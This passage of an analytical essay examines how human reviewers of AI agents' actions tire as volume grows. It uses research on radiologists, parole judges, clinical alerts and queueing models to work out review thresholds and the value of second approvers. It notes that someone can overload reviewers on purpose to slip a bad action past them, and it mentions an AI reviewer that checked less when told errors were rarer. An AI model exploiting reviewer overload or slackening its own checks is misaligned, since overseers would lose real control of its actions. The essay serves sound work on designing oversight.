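These results fit a shift in the criterion, but that shift should also have made readers miss a few more cancers. Among healthy women, the false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases of a working day to 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. By the equal-spread formulas, this means the criterion rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. A reader who had been finding 80% of cancers would find 76% after that rise. The study could easily have failed to detect a drop that small, because its confidence interval runs from a 21% fall to a 3% rise in the odds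 of detecting a cancer over 200 cases.

A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe did find that detected cancers fell slightly, by 5%, over the first 100 cases of a session. False alarms fell by 19%. Together, these drops are close to what would happen if radiologists had only become less willing to flag a case. However, the radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later, and nobody reversed the order of the cases to check.

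If the invoice reviewer's cut-off rose by 0.14, *h* would fall from 60% to 55% and *f* from 5% to 3.7%. The check on a large invoice would then be worth $53 instead of $58, a far smaller loss than halving the time per case would cause.

After at least eight hours away from reading, specialists began by recalling about 5% of women, and after shorter breaks they began slightly lower. This is the opposite of the effect a simple theory of fatigue predicts for breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting screeners read several batches without interruption if they wish. The specialists each read at least 5,000 women's X-rays a year and chose their own pace and breaks, so the advice may not suit a developer whom an agent interrupts all afternoon.

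A second study, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), tested whether long hours push Swedish telephone nurses towards habitual or cautious answers. It compared nurses in the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped and took calls from the same queue. Nurses on the morning shift had already worked 6.5 hours on average, compared with 0.6 for those on the afternoon shift. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before seeing the data.

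The tired nurses chose their own most common urgency rating about as often as the fresh ones (odds ratio 1.07, 95% credible interval 0.94 to 1.20). They rated calls as only 0.05 standard deviations more urgent. A separate comparison of calls before and after breaks also showed no sign of decision fatigue. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

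Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning and 21.1% at about midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute the difference to the calls themselves, since people with minor complaints can wait for a clinic to open. A less careful analysis would have attributed it to fatigue. Many earlier studies used the time of day as their measure of fatigue, so they may have made this mistake.

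However, the nurses' records do not show which ratings were right, so tired nurses could have made more errors in both directions without changing the average. Evidence from finance, where the right answer eventually becomes known, is less reassuring. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more in a day. But analysts may leave the hardest companies until last, and that study had nothing like the nurses' overlapping shifts to rule this out.

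### Too little to hold attention

The oldest research on tired reviewers is about people who watch for a signal. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

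The definition of a performance decrement can hide which type of error has changed. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, count either fewer detections or fewer false alarms as a decrement. By that definition, the English breast screeners had a decrement even though their work improved.

Overload, as well as boredom, seems to contribute to the decline in performance over time. In laboratory tasks, the decline is largest when events come quickly or when people have to compare each event with one they remember. At an international airport, 22 baggage screeners who controlled their own pace showed little decline at low and medium workloads, but a clear one at high workloads. Letting screeners work for up to an hour, with breaks when they chose, did not reduce detection compared with the usual 20 minutes.

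Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 earlier studies of the vigilance decrement, of which only four examined real work. They point out that Mackworth's observers could miss a signal by looking away, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader decides. A permission prompt also waits for an answer. Someone watching an agent's log scroll past, ready to stop the agent if it goes wrong, is in the same position as Mackworth's observers, so their attention should decline more steeply than that of someone answering prompts.

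A reviewer whose attention lapses at a prompt will probably approve the action. If the invoice reviewer approved half of all payments without thinking and judged the rest as usual, *h* would be 30% and *f* 2.5%. Under the equal-spread formulas, *d′* would appear to fall from 1.9 to 1.4 and the cut-off to rise from 1.64 to 1.96. A reviewer who examined every payment less well could produce the same figures. A company would need other evidence, such as the time spent on each payment, to distinguish the two kinds of reviewer.

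### The parole rulings

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the best-known and most disputed study of tired decision-makers, examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions start choosing the easier option, which was to leave the prisoner in prison. Granting a request took an average of 7.4 minutes and a written verdict of 90 words, while refusing one took 5.2 minutes and 47 words. *Status Quo Theory Revisited* (2019) points out that if the order of cases is random, the parole rate should stay constant through a session unless something other than the merits affects the rulings.

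Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. They reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. In their data, prisoners with lawyers won 35% of the time and those without won 15%. This could explain part of the drop. But even if a session began only with represented prisoners and ended only with unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall by 20 percentage points, much less than in the original study. Danziger and colleagues also found that the downward trend remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had lawyers.

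A second objection is that the way judges schedule cases around breaks could produce the pattern, even without any difference between early and late prisoners. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) simulated a perfectly consistent judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break. With five minutes left, 46% of the cases that would end in refusal could still fit into the session, compared with only 12% of those that would end in release. The last cases before a break are then mostly refusals, and the postponed releases are heard at the start of the next session. The simulated release rates followed much the same curve as the real ones.

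This simulation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say judges knew nothing about that case in advance. When Glöckner simulated a judge without this foresight, the fall was only about 15% and came from other features of the data and analysis, chiefly the removal of the last 5% of cases in each session. The artefact could therefore account for most of the effect or little of it, depending on what judges could tell from the waiting room or the size of a file.

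Newer data from the same boards show a weaker pattern. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings and found that the grant rate fell from about 60% to about 30% during a session. The analysis kept the last cases in each session, and found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length or that lawyers explained the trend. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. A case's position in the session probably affected some rulings, but perhaps half as much as the original study's famous figure implies. It is still unclear whether tiredness, hunger or something else was responsible.

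### Which answer is easy

The parole judges rejected more requests late in a session. For agent prompts, approval is the easy answer because a rejection can hold up the work, so the same tendency to choose the easy answer would make reviewers reject fewer prompts. This kind of shift lowers both *h* and *f* but does not change *d′*.

If the evidence about prisoners follows a single bell curve, a fall from 60% to 30% in favourable rulings corresponds to a shift of about 0.78 standard deviations in the cut-off. If the invoice reviewer's cut-off shifted equally far towards approval, *h* would halve to 30%, *f* would fall to 0.8%, and the value of checking a large invoice would drop from $58 to $29.

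In some medical decisions, the easy answer is yes. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. The usual explanation is that writing a prescription is quicker than explaining to a patient why they don't need one. But as with the nurses' midnight calls, different patients may come at different times, which could also explain the trends. Andersson and colleagues add that researchers can usually decide which answer was the easy one after seeing the results, so almost any trend can look like fatigue. With approval prompts, researchers can at least make a clear prediction in advance.

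### When alerts multiply

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of software alerts about drug interactions and missed care. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Their records covered about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

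Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each extra reminder per patient visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. More than a quarter of reminders were such repeats.

If each additional reminder lowers the acceptance rate by exactly 30%, adding reminders eventually reduces the number clinicians accept. With *n* reminders per visit, the number accepted is proportional to *n* × 0.7^*n*, which peaks at about three reminders, close to the median of 3.2 that these clinicians received. Going from three to six would cut the number accepted by nearly a third. The confidence interval for the 30% figure is consistent with a peak anywhere between two and five reminders.

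But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, and did not assign those numbers at random. Clinicians who received more may have had sicker patients and better reasons to postpone a vaccine. They also did not check whether each reminder was right for the patient, so clinicians may have accepted fewer because the reminders were less useful, not because they were paying less attention. An influential earlier review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

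Ancker and colleagues found that the amount of work, measured in patients or visits per year, did not predict acceptance. This is weak evidence that busyness is harmless, since a clinician with more visits a year may just work more days. Responses to six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over the following months. But in another study they cite, responses to an alert for recruiting patients to clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

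Drug warnings are closer to an approval step, because the clinician decides whether a possibly dangerous order should go ahead. Clinicians heeded less than 1% of them. If *p* is the share of warnings that call for a change and *h* is the share of those that clinicians heed, then clinicians heed at least *ph* of all warnings, so *h* is at most the share of all warnings heeded divided by *p*. If at least 5% of the warnings called for a change, clinicians caught fewer than 20% of those orders at the prompt, although some may have overridden a warning and then monitored the patient more closely.

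### The shape of *h*(*n*) and *f*(*n*)

Up to some volume, a reviewer can give every request the time it needs. The breast-screening results suggest that in this range *h*(*n*) is nearly flat and *f*(*n*) falls slightly as the reviewer settles into the work. If false alarms are the main concern, the check may therefore be worth a little more per case at a moderate volume than at a very low one. Over months, a higher volume may also build skill, which would fit the patent examiners' recovery after each promotion.

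Beyond that volume *h*(*n*) should fall, but the studies disagree about how fast. Suppose the invoice reviewer can properly check 1,000 payments a month, of which 10 are bad, and catches 6. The company then sends 2,000 payments with the same base rate, so 20 are bad:

| What happens at double the volume | *h* | *f* | Bad payments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer keeps up without loss | 60% | 5% | 12 |
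| The reviewer halves the time per payment | 38% | 5% | 7.6 |
| The reviewer checks half and approves the rest unread | 30% | 2.5% | 6 |
| Scrutiny falls as reminder acceptance would from three to six per visit | 21% | 1.7% | 4.1 |

The patent studies make the first row unlikely when time is very short. They fit the second row best, since examiners with half the time still rejected many applications. The last row is the only one where the reviewer catches fewer bad payments by reviewing more payments. That row is based on the comparison between clinicians, and its confidence interval for *h* is 13% to 33%, or 2.6 to 6.6 bad payments caught. The drop among Anthropic's testers is about as steep, but neither comparison was randomised.

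The point at which *h*(*n*) starts to fall is even less certain. Specialists read 200 X-rays in a session without a measurable loss, while reminder acceptance was already lower among clinicians who received four per visit than among those who received three. None of these studies varied the number of requests at random while measuring both *h* and *f*, so a company cannot use them to find that point, and it is still unknown whether extra requests raise or lower the total number of errors its reviewers catch.

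## How the review threshold and the reviewer's accuracy determine each other

When a company chooses a review threshold, it also sets its reviewers' workload, which affects their accuracy. Lowering the threshold sends them more actions, so each one gets less attention. The added actions are also less risky than those already under review, so bad actions make up a smaller share of what reviewers see. Both changes can lower the catch rate *h*. The best threshold in turn depends on *h*, so the company has to work out both together.

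Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them bad, and software ranks them by estimated risk. One reviewer checks every action the company sends for review. As in the database reset example, a bad action costs $5,000 if it runs, a wrong rejection costs $50 and a review costs $5. The error rates are invented.

| Actions reviewed | Bad ones among them | Share bad | *h* | *f* | Bad actions stopped | Value per day |
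|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 50 | 7 | 14% | 80% | 10% | 5.6 | $27,500 |
| Riskiest 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 50% | 6% | 4.5 | $20,900 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 15% | 1.4% | 1.5 | $1,800 |

Under full review, the reviewer sees all 10 bad actions and approves 8.5 of them. The company pays for 20 times as many reviews as it would if it reviewed only the riskiest 50 actions, and stops about a quarter as many bad ones. At these costs, blocking the riskiest 50 outright would save even more, about $32,900 a day, but reviewing them is the better choice if stopping a sound action costs more than about $190.

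Rarity alone would make *h* fall less steeply. If rarer errors raised this reviewer's cut-off as much as rarer targets did in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, and nothing else changed, *h* would be about 72% at 200 requests and 61% at 1,000. Full review would then stop 6.1 bad actions, slightly more than reviewing only the riskiest 50.

Lost attention can do far more damage. Suppose the reviewer has the same total time whatever the volume, and catches a constant share of the remaining errors with each extra minute spent on a request. Then *h* would fall from 80% to 33% at 200 requests and 8% at 1,000, even lower than in the table. For comparison, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers was about 70% lower after 50 prompts than early in a session.

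Reviewers may also choose to make less effort when errors are rarer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts more when researchers told it that the error rate was higher, though this isn't direct evidence about people. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses workers who can hand in an AI system's output unchanged. If their pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting any effort from them grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. A lower review threshold gives reviewers a similar reason to make less effort, because the average request is more likely to be sound.

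### What one more request costs

To find the best volume, rank the actions from riskiest to safest and let *G*(*n*) be the number of bad ones among the first *n*. Compared with letting everything run, reviewing those *n* actions is worth

*V*(*n*) = *h*(*n*)*LG*(*n*) − *f*(*n*)*B*(*n* − *G*(*n*)) − *cn*

Now add one more action, whose chance of being bad is *g*. On average this raises *G* by *g*. It also changes the reviewer's error rates slightly, by *h′* and *f′*. The value of review changes by

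*g*(*hL* + *fB*) − (*fB* + *c*) + *h′LG* − *f′B*(*n* − *G*)

The action is worth reviewing only if this sum is positive, which means that its risk must exceed

[*fB* + *c* − *h′LG* + *f′B*(*n* − *G*)] / (*hL* + *fB*)

If accuracy does not depend on volume, *h′* and *f′* are zero and this is the static break-even rate. The two new terms are the effect of one more request on all the other reviews. If *h* falls as volume rises, *h′* is negative, so −*h′LG* raises the threshold. This term is the expected loss from bad actions that the reviewer would otherwise have caught. The term *f′B*(*n* − *G*) is the value lost to extra wrong rejections among the other requests. If a busy reviewer rejects fewer sound actions, as in the table, this term is negative and offsets some of the loss from missed bad actions.

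The table fits a pattern in which each doubling of the volume lowers *h* by 15 percentage points and *f* by 2. The risk of the *n*th action is about 14/*n*^1.5, which is 4% for the 50th action and 0.5% for the 200th.

At 50 requests a day, one more request lowers *h* by about 0.43 percentage points. This costs about $151 across the seven bad actions already under review, minus about $1 saved through fewer wrong rejections. The new request also adds $10 in costs from its own review and the chance of a wrong rejection, so it must prevent about $160 of expected loss to be worthwhile. Reviewing a bad action saves $4,000 on average, so the new action must have at least a 4% chance of being bad. The 50th action has that level of risk, so the best volume is about 50 requests a day. The static rule would set the threshold at 0.25%, one-sixteenth as high.

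Some recent models also account for the harm each request does to others, but they measure that harm as delay. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that the best threshold for sending tasks to people rises with the backlog. It falls when the AI becomes less reliable, because more human review is then worth some extra waiting. If workload and unreliability are too high together, no threshold can both keep the system safe and stop the queue from growing forever.

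In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule for a language model that can pass questions to experts. The model should pass on a question when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of review plus the delay to later questions. Both models leave out reviewer error. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and Wang and Rachev count only the cost of review and the delay. Adding a falling catch rate would raise the best threshold further.

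The marginal rule compares only neighbouring volumes, which can mislead a company whose reviewers are overloaded. Once *h* has reached its lowest level, *h′* is zero, and one more request doesn't lower *h* any further. Following the rule may then lead the company to add more review even though far less would be better. Such a company needs to compare the total value at very different volumes, as the table does.

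### When old measurements set the threshold

Suppose the company measures its reviewer's error rates at 50 requests a day and treats them as fixed. The static threshold is 0.25%, and 318 actions a day exceed it. The company expects to stop 7.5 bad actions, which would make the check worth about $34,500 a day. But at 318 requests a day, the reviewer catches only 40% of bad actions and stops 3.8, so the check is worth $16,500.

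A sensible manager would measure the reviewer's error rates again. With the new rates, the static threshold rises to 0.37% and the volume falls to 246 requests. Repeating the process moves the volume to 260 and then to 257, where it settles. The threshold now matches the reviewer's measured accuracy, but the company stops only 4.1 bad actions a day, and the check is worth about $8,900 a day less than it was at 50 requests. The manager gets no warning of this loss, because each new measurement gives the same threshold.

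In the general problem, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction, using a rule changes the data that people later fit it to. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated refitting settles at a single stable point if the costs are mathematically well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the rule. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), nothing guarantees this if those conditions fail. Even a stable point may not be close to the best one, and in the example it is not.

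If the reviewer's accuracy drops sharply above a certain volume, the same procedure may never settle. Suppose that at up to 200 requests a day the reviewer catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, but above 200 catches only 10% and wrongly rejects 1%. After measuring accuracy at a low volume, the company sends 318 requests a day. It then finds that the catch rate is 10%, raises the threshold to 1.1% and sends 118. At that volume the reviewer catches 80% again, so the company lowers the threshold and goes back to sending 318.

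Out-of-date information can also cause such swings. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) models customers who choose a queue using old reports of its length. If customers respond weakly to the reports, the queues can settle no matter how old the reports are, but if they respond strongly, the queues can settle only if the reports are recent. A company that resets its threshold each quarter from the previous quarter's accuracy would probably do better to move it only part of the way to the newly calculated value each time.

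Other ways of adjusting the threshold can lead to more than one stable state. Suppose a company leaves its threshold alone as long as no more than five bad actions a day get through, and reviews more whenever that limit is exceeded. At 50 requests a day, 4.4 bad actions get through, so nothing changes. If a scare prompts the company to review 150 a day, slightly more than five get through. The company responds by reviewing more, which lets more through, until it is reviewing all 1,000 actions and 8.5 bad ones run each day. It then stays there, because its rule never calls for less review.

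*Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025) shows that a queue can similarly have several stable states when people work more slowly as the load rises. A temporary surge could therefore leave a review team with a long queue even after new requests return to their normal rate. Someone who wants a bad action approved can also overload reviewers on purpose.

The company may also misjudge the actions it doesn't review. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. A few lucky early results can make the system overestimate the language model's accuracy on one kind of answer. It then stops sending such answers to experts and loses the feedback that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of the language model's accuracy and sends more answers for review until it has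 enough evidence.

### Simulations of tiring reviewers

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan simulated the loop with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying code. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not run at all. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk, and the simulation sent actions that scored above a threshold to a reviewer.

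The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. At all three capacities, sending everything let more dangerous actions through than sending about two-thirds of them:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
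|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve, did not measure it in people, and calls the result a direct consequence of the assumption. The simulation shows that more review can give less protection if reviewers tire in this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

The 64% and 72% are also poor targets for a real agent. Turan chose hard cases, two-thirds of them dangerous, so any good threshold had to send most of them to the reviewer. If only 1% of actions were bad, the safest share to send would probably be much smaller. The simulated reviewer also never recovers during the run, whereas a developer who gets 125 requests over a week has time to rest.

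The order of the requests also matters, because in this model a request affects only the reviews that come after it. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, any extra requests would come last and wouldn't affect the riskier reviews, so full review would be safest even with this fatigue curve. But an agent asks for permission as it works, and a company usually can't wait until the end of the day to sort the requests.

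Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system that takes a simulated person's fatigue into account when deciding whether to classify each image in a series itself or pass it to that person. As the person handles more images, their accuracy improves at first, then falls along an S-shaped curve. Only images passed to the person add to their fatigue, and the person recovers fully between sessions.

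On a standard set of images in 100 categories, the system averaged 74.0% accuracy across different ways of dividing the work, compared with 71.0% for the best system that assumed constant human accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tested fatigue patterns that the systems had not been specifically trained on, the system's advantage was about 2.5 points if the person stayed accurate and over 4 points if they tired.

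Dividing the work between the person and the AI also worked better than giving it all to either one when the person tired at a normal or rapid rate, but not when the person stayed accurate. The marginal rule predicts this, because limiting a reviewer's workload protects accuracy only if accuracy depends on workload.

Zhang and colleagues compared their curve with an older mammography study in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That fall is within the range they simulated, but the much larger English screening study found no measurable fall over 200 cases. The simulated person in Zhang and colleagues' model also classifies each image from scratch, so the model leaves out the effect of seeing the AI's answer first.

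Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let the person's accuracy change over time without assuming a particular curve. Their system learns when the person tends to be accurate and adjusts to recent results. On a simple image task that used the accuracy curves of three real annotators, the system was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a similar system that ignored time. With the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

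In this model, a person's accuracy depends on the time, not on how many cases they have handled. Sending fewer cases therefore does nothing to keep them fresh, so the model covers how accuracy affects the review threshold but not how the threshold affects accuracy. It does show what a system can learn from a reviewer's past results. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely passes cases to a person cannot detect when that person recovers. A company could make the same mistake if it stopped sending requests to a reviewer after a bad afternoon.

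### When checking less is rational

Reviewers may check less under pressure even if they aren't tired or careless. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team that reviews AI drafts. Errors the team misses come back later as repair work. A reviewer judges at a glance the chance π that a draft contains an error, then decides how many hours *r* to spend on it. The chance that an error remains after review is π*e*^(−κ*r*), where κ measures the reviewer's skill. The model assigns a penalty *K* to each missed error and a penalty θ to each hour of review, because other tasks have to wait during that hour.

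The reviewer minimises the total cost, θ*r* + *K*π*e*^(−κ*r*). The result is a review threshold of

π\* = θ/(κ*K*)

The reviewer skips drafts whose risk is below the threshold π\*. The reviewer checks a riskier draft until its remaining risk falls to π\*, so the catch rate for a draft of risk π is 1 − π\*/π. The threshold therefore determines which drafts the reviewer checks and how well.

The cost of time, θ, depends on how busy the team is. An extra hour of review causes little delay when the team has time to spare, but a great deal when it is close to capacity. How much the team checks also affects how close to capacity it is, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for a value of θ that leads to the amount of checking that produces that same value.

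In the worked example, the review threshold is a 10.6% chance of an error, and it rises to 32.9% when risky drafts become more common. A draft with a 60% chance of an error then gets 18 minutes of review instead of 52, and the reviewer catches 45% of the errors in such drafts instead of 82%. A draft with a 30% chance of an error gets no review instead of about half an hour. Because errors take time to check and repair, reviewers miss more of them when they become more common, which is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect.

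The equation for θ can have several solutions. Bartolucci and Vivo report the smallest, which a lightly loaded team would naturally reach. The larger ones describe congested teams that check less. Their model does not cover how a team moves between these states, so it cannot be used to estimate how large a surge in workload would cause a lasting fall in scrutiny.

The model also assumes that all reviewers share one pool of time, that judging a draft's risk takes no effort and that nobody rejects sound work. Reviewers in the model weigh the full loss from an escaped error. A reviewer who weighs only half of that loss would use twice the threshold at the same θ. Someone who is held responsible for a long queue but not for later damage may therefore check even less than the model predicts.

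Checking less is rational here only because the reviewer cannot change how many drafts they receive. The company can reduce that number by slowing the agent, adding reviewers or sending fewer actions for review. Sorkin and Woods similarly found in 1985 that designers could improve performance considerably by accounting for the operator's workload when setting an alarm's cut-off.

### When full review would still be best

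If we ignore the cost of review and wrong rejections, full review is best when *h* falls by a smaller proportion than *G* rises. In the original example, reviewing 1,000 requests instead of 50 raises *G* from 7 to 10. The reviewer would then have to catch at least 56% of bad actions to stop as many as before, and about 66% for the check to be worth as much as before.

Reviewers with enough time might manage this, as the breast-screening results suggest, especially if the agent asks for few approvals. Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Otherwise, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and more errors go undetected.

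Growth can use up spare capacity quickly. By Naito's formula, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant. Naito calls the limit an uncalibrated hypothesis. The analysis is also about institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. A company has more control because it can limit what its own agents do.

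Full review can also be best when the software is bad at ranking risk. If it did no better than chance, an average of 1% of the actions it sent would be bad at any volume, or half a bad action in 50, so sending fewer would not focus the reviewer on the bad ones. At the catch rates in the table, the reviewer would stop 0.4 bad actions a day when reviewing 50, 1.0 when reviewing 200 and 1.5 when reviewing everything. The actual catch rates would not be exactly the same, because the share of bad actions affects them.

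In Turan's set of hard cases, the scoring software could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer too, which is a serious objection to relying on a risk threshold for agents. A model that scores risk may also underrate the same actions that misled the agent. The company should therefore review a random sample of actions below the threshold to estimate how many bad ones its ranking misses.

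The company also has to find out how quickly its reviewers' accuracy falls as their workload grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how many seeded errors they catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. To choose that maximum, it could randomly assign reviewers to different daily volumes and place the same kinds of seeded errors in each workload. With 50 seeded errors at each volume, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% would be easy to detect, but a fall to 70% could well go unnoticed.

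## What a second or third approver adds

A company that hires more reviewers can divide the requests among them, so each person has more time, or it can have several people check the same request. Hospitals, for example, often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it.

### Independent approvers

Suppose any reviewer can block an action, and each one decides independently. A bad action runs only if all *k* reviewers miss it, and a sound action runs only if all *k* approve it. Together they have the error rates

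*h*(team) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*k* and *f*(team) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

In the invoice example, where 1% of payments are bad and each review costs $1, this gives:

| Reviewers | Bad payments caught | Sound payments rejected | Value, large invoices | Value, small invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | $58 | −$0.79 |
| 2 | 84% | 10% | $80 | −$2.25 |
| 3 | 94% | 14% | $88 | −$3.95 |

A second reviewer can catch only the 40% of bad payments that the first missed, and a third only the 16% that both missed. Each added reviewer also raises wrong rejections by almost five percentage points. On large invoices, a fourth reviewer would bring a net gain of about $2 per payment, and a fifth would cost slightly more than they saved. On small invoices, every extra reviewer increases the loss.

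The improvement on large invoices comes partly from greater skill and partly from the team being more willing to reject. By the equal-spread formulas, two independent reviewers perform like one person with a *d′* of 2.3, compared with 1.9 for each alone. A company can get the second effect without hiring anyone, because one reviewer who lowered the cut-off to its best level for large invoices would be worth $86 a payment, which is more than two reviewers who kept the old cut-off.

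### Who can overrule whom

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a 1986 paper by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, compares two ways for fallible people to choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one person's approval is enough, even if someone else has rejected the project. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, adds committees, which approve a project if enough members agree, and examines how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require.

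With three invoice reviewers, the choice of rule matters more than the number of people:

| Rule for three reviewers | Bad payments caught | Sound payments rejected | Value, large invoices | Value, small invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any can block (hierarchy) | 94% | 14% | $88 | −$3.95 |
| Majority decides (committee) | 65% | 0.7% | $62 | −$1.85 |
| Any can approve (polyarchy) | 22% | 0.01% | $19 | −$2.57 |

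If any one of the three reviewers can approve a payment, the company pays for three reviews and gets a much worse check on large invoices than one reviewer would provide. Requiring a majority barely changes the catch rate but removes most of the wrong rejections. Majority rule therefore suits small invoices, where it would be worth $1.15 a payment if reviews were free, compared with 21 cents for a single reviewer.

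The best rule depends on the stakes. A reviewer is 12 times as likely to reject a bad payment as a sound one (60% against 5%) and 0.42 times as likely to approve it (40% against 95%). One rejection and two approvals are therefore about 2.1 times as likely for a bad payment as for a sound one. Under the criterion formula, the company should reject a large invoice when this ratio is above 0.2 and a small one when it is above 9.9, so one objection from three reviewers should stop the large payment but not the small one.

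The same reasoning gives the strongest argument for a second approval. After one approval, a large payment still carries an expected loss of $42, which is more than the $20 cost of holding it. A second independent approval lowers the expected loss to $18, so paying becomes the better choice. But the saving is too small to cover the cost of the two reviews, and blocking every large invoice would still be about 13 cents cheaper per payment. A third reviewer would make review clearly cheaper than blocking.

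Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a second approver when an organisation uses AI for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in video footage to a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

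Requiring two people to verify a match separately stops one from copying the other's answer, but they can still both misidentify the same blurred face.

### When approvers share a blind spot

Suppose nobody can recognise 30% of bad payments from what the approval screen shows, and every reviewer approves them. A reviewer who catches 60% of all bad payments must then be catching 86% of the recognisable ones. A second reviewer catches most of the recognisable ones that are left, and after that there is almost nothing to find:

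| Reviewers | Caught if misses are independent | Caught with the blind spot | Value with the blind spot, large invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | $58 |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | $65 |
| 3 | 94% | 70% | $64 |

Two reviewers now both miss 31% of bad payments instead of 16%. The difference is the variance of the miss rate across payments, as in Eckhardt and Lee's result for separately written programs. Wrong rejections still rise to 10% with two reviewers and 14% with three, because the reviewers' mistakes on sound payments remain independent. As a result, the second reviewer adds less than $7 a payment instead of $22, and the third costs more than they save.

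A well-known formula for correlated experts expresses this kind of overlap as a smaller number of independent ones. If *k* people estimate the same quantity, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent people. The formula comes from the error variance of an average. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of *k* correlated estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*, and the average of *n* independent ones has σ²/*n*. Setting these equal gives *n*. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low". At a correlation of 0.7, roughly what Steyvers and colleagues found for two people's confidence about the same photographs, two people are worth 1.2 independent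 ones, and a crowd is worth 1.4.

The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, such as three engineers' forecasts of how long an outage would last, and does not give a catch rate. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.64, so the ceiling is 1.56 independent reviewers. Putting 1.56 reviewers into the catch-rate formula gives 76%, but no number of reviewers in that example can catch more than 70%.

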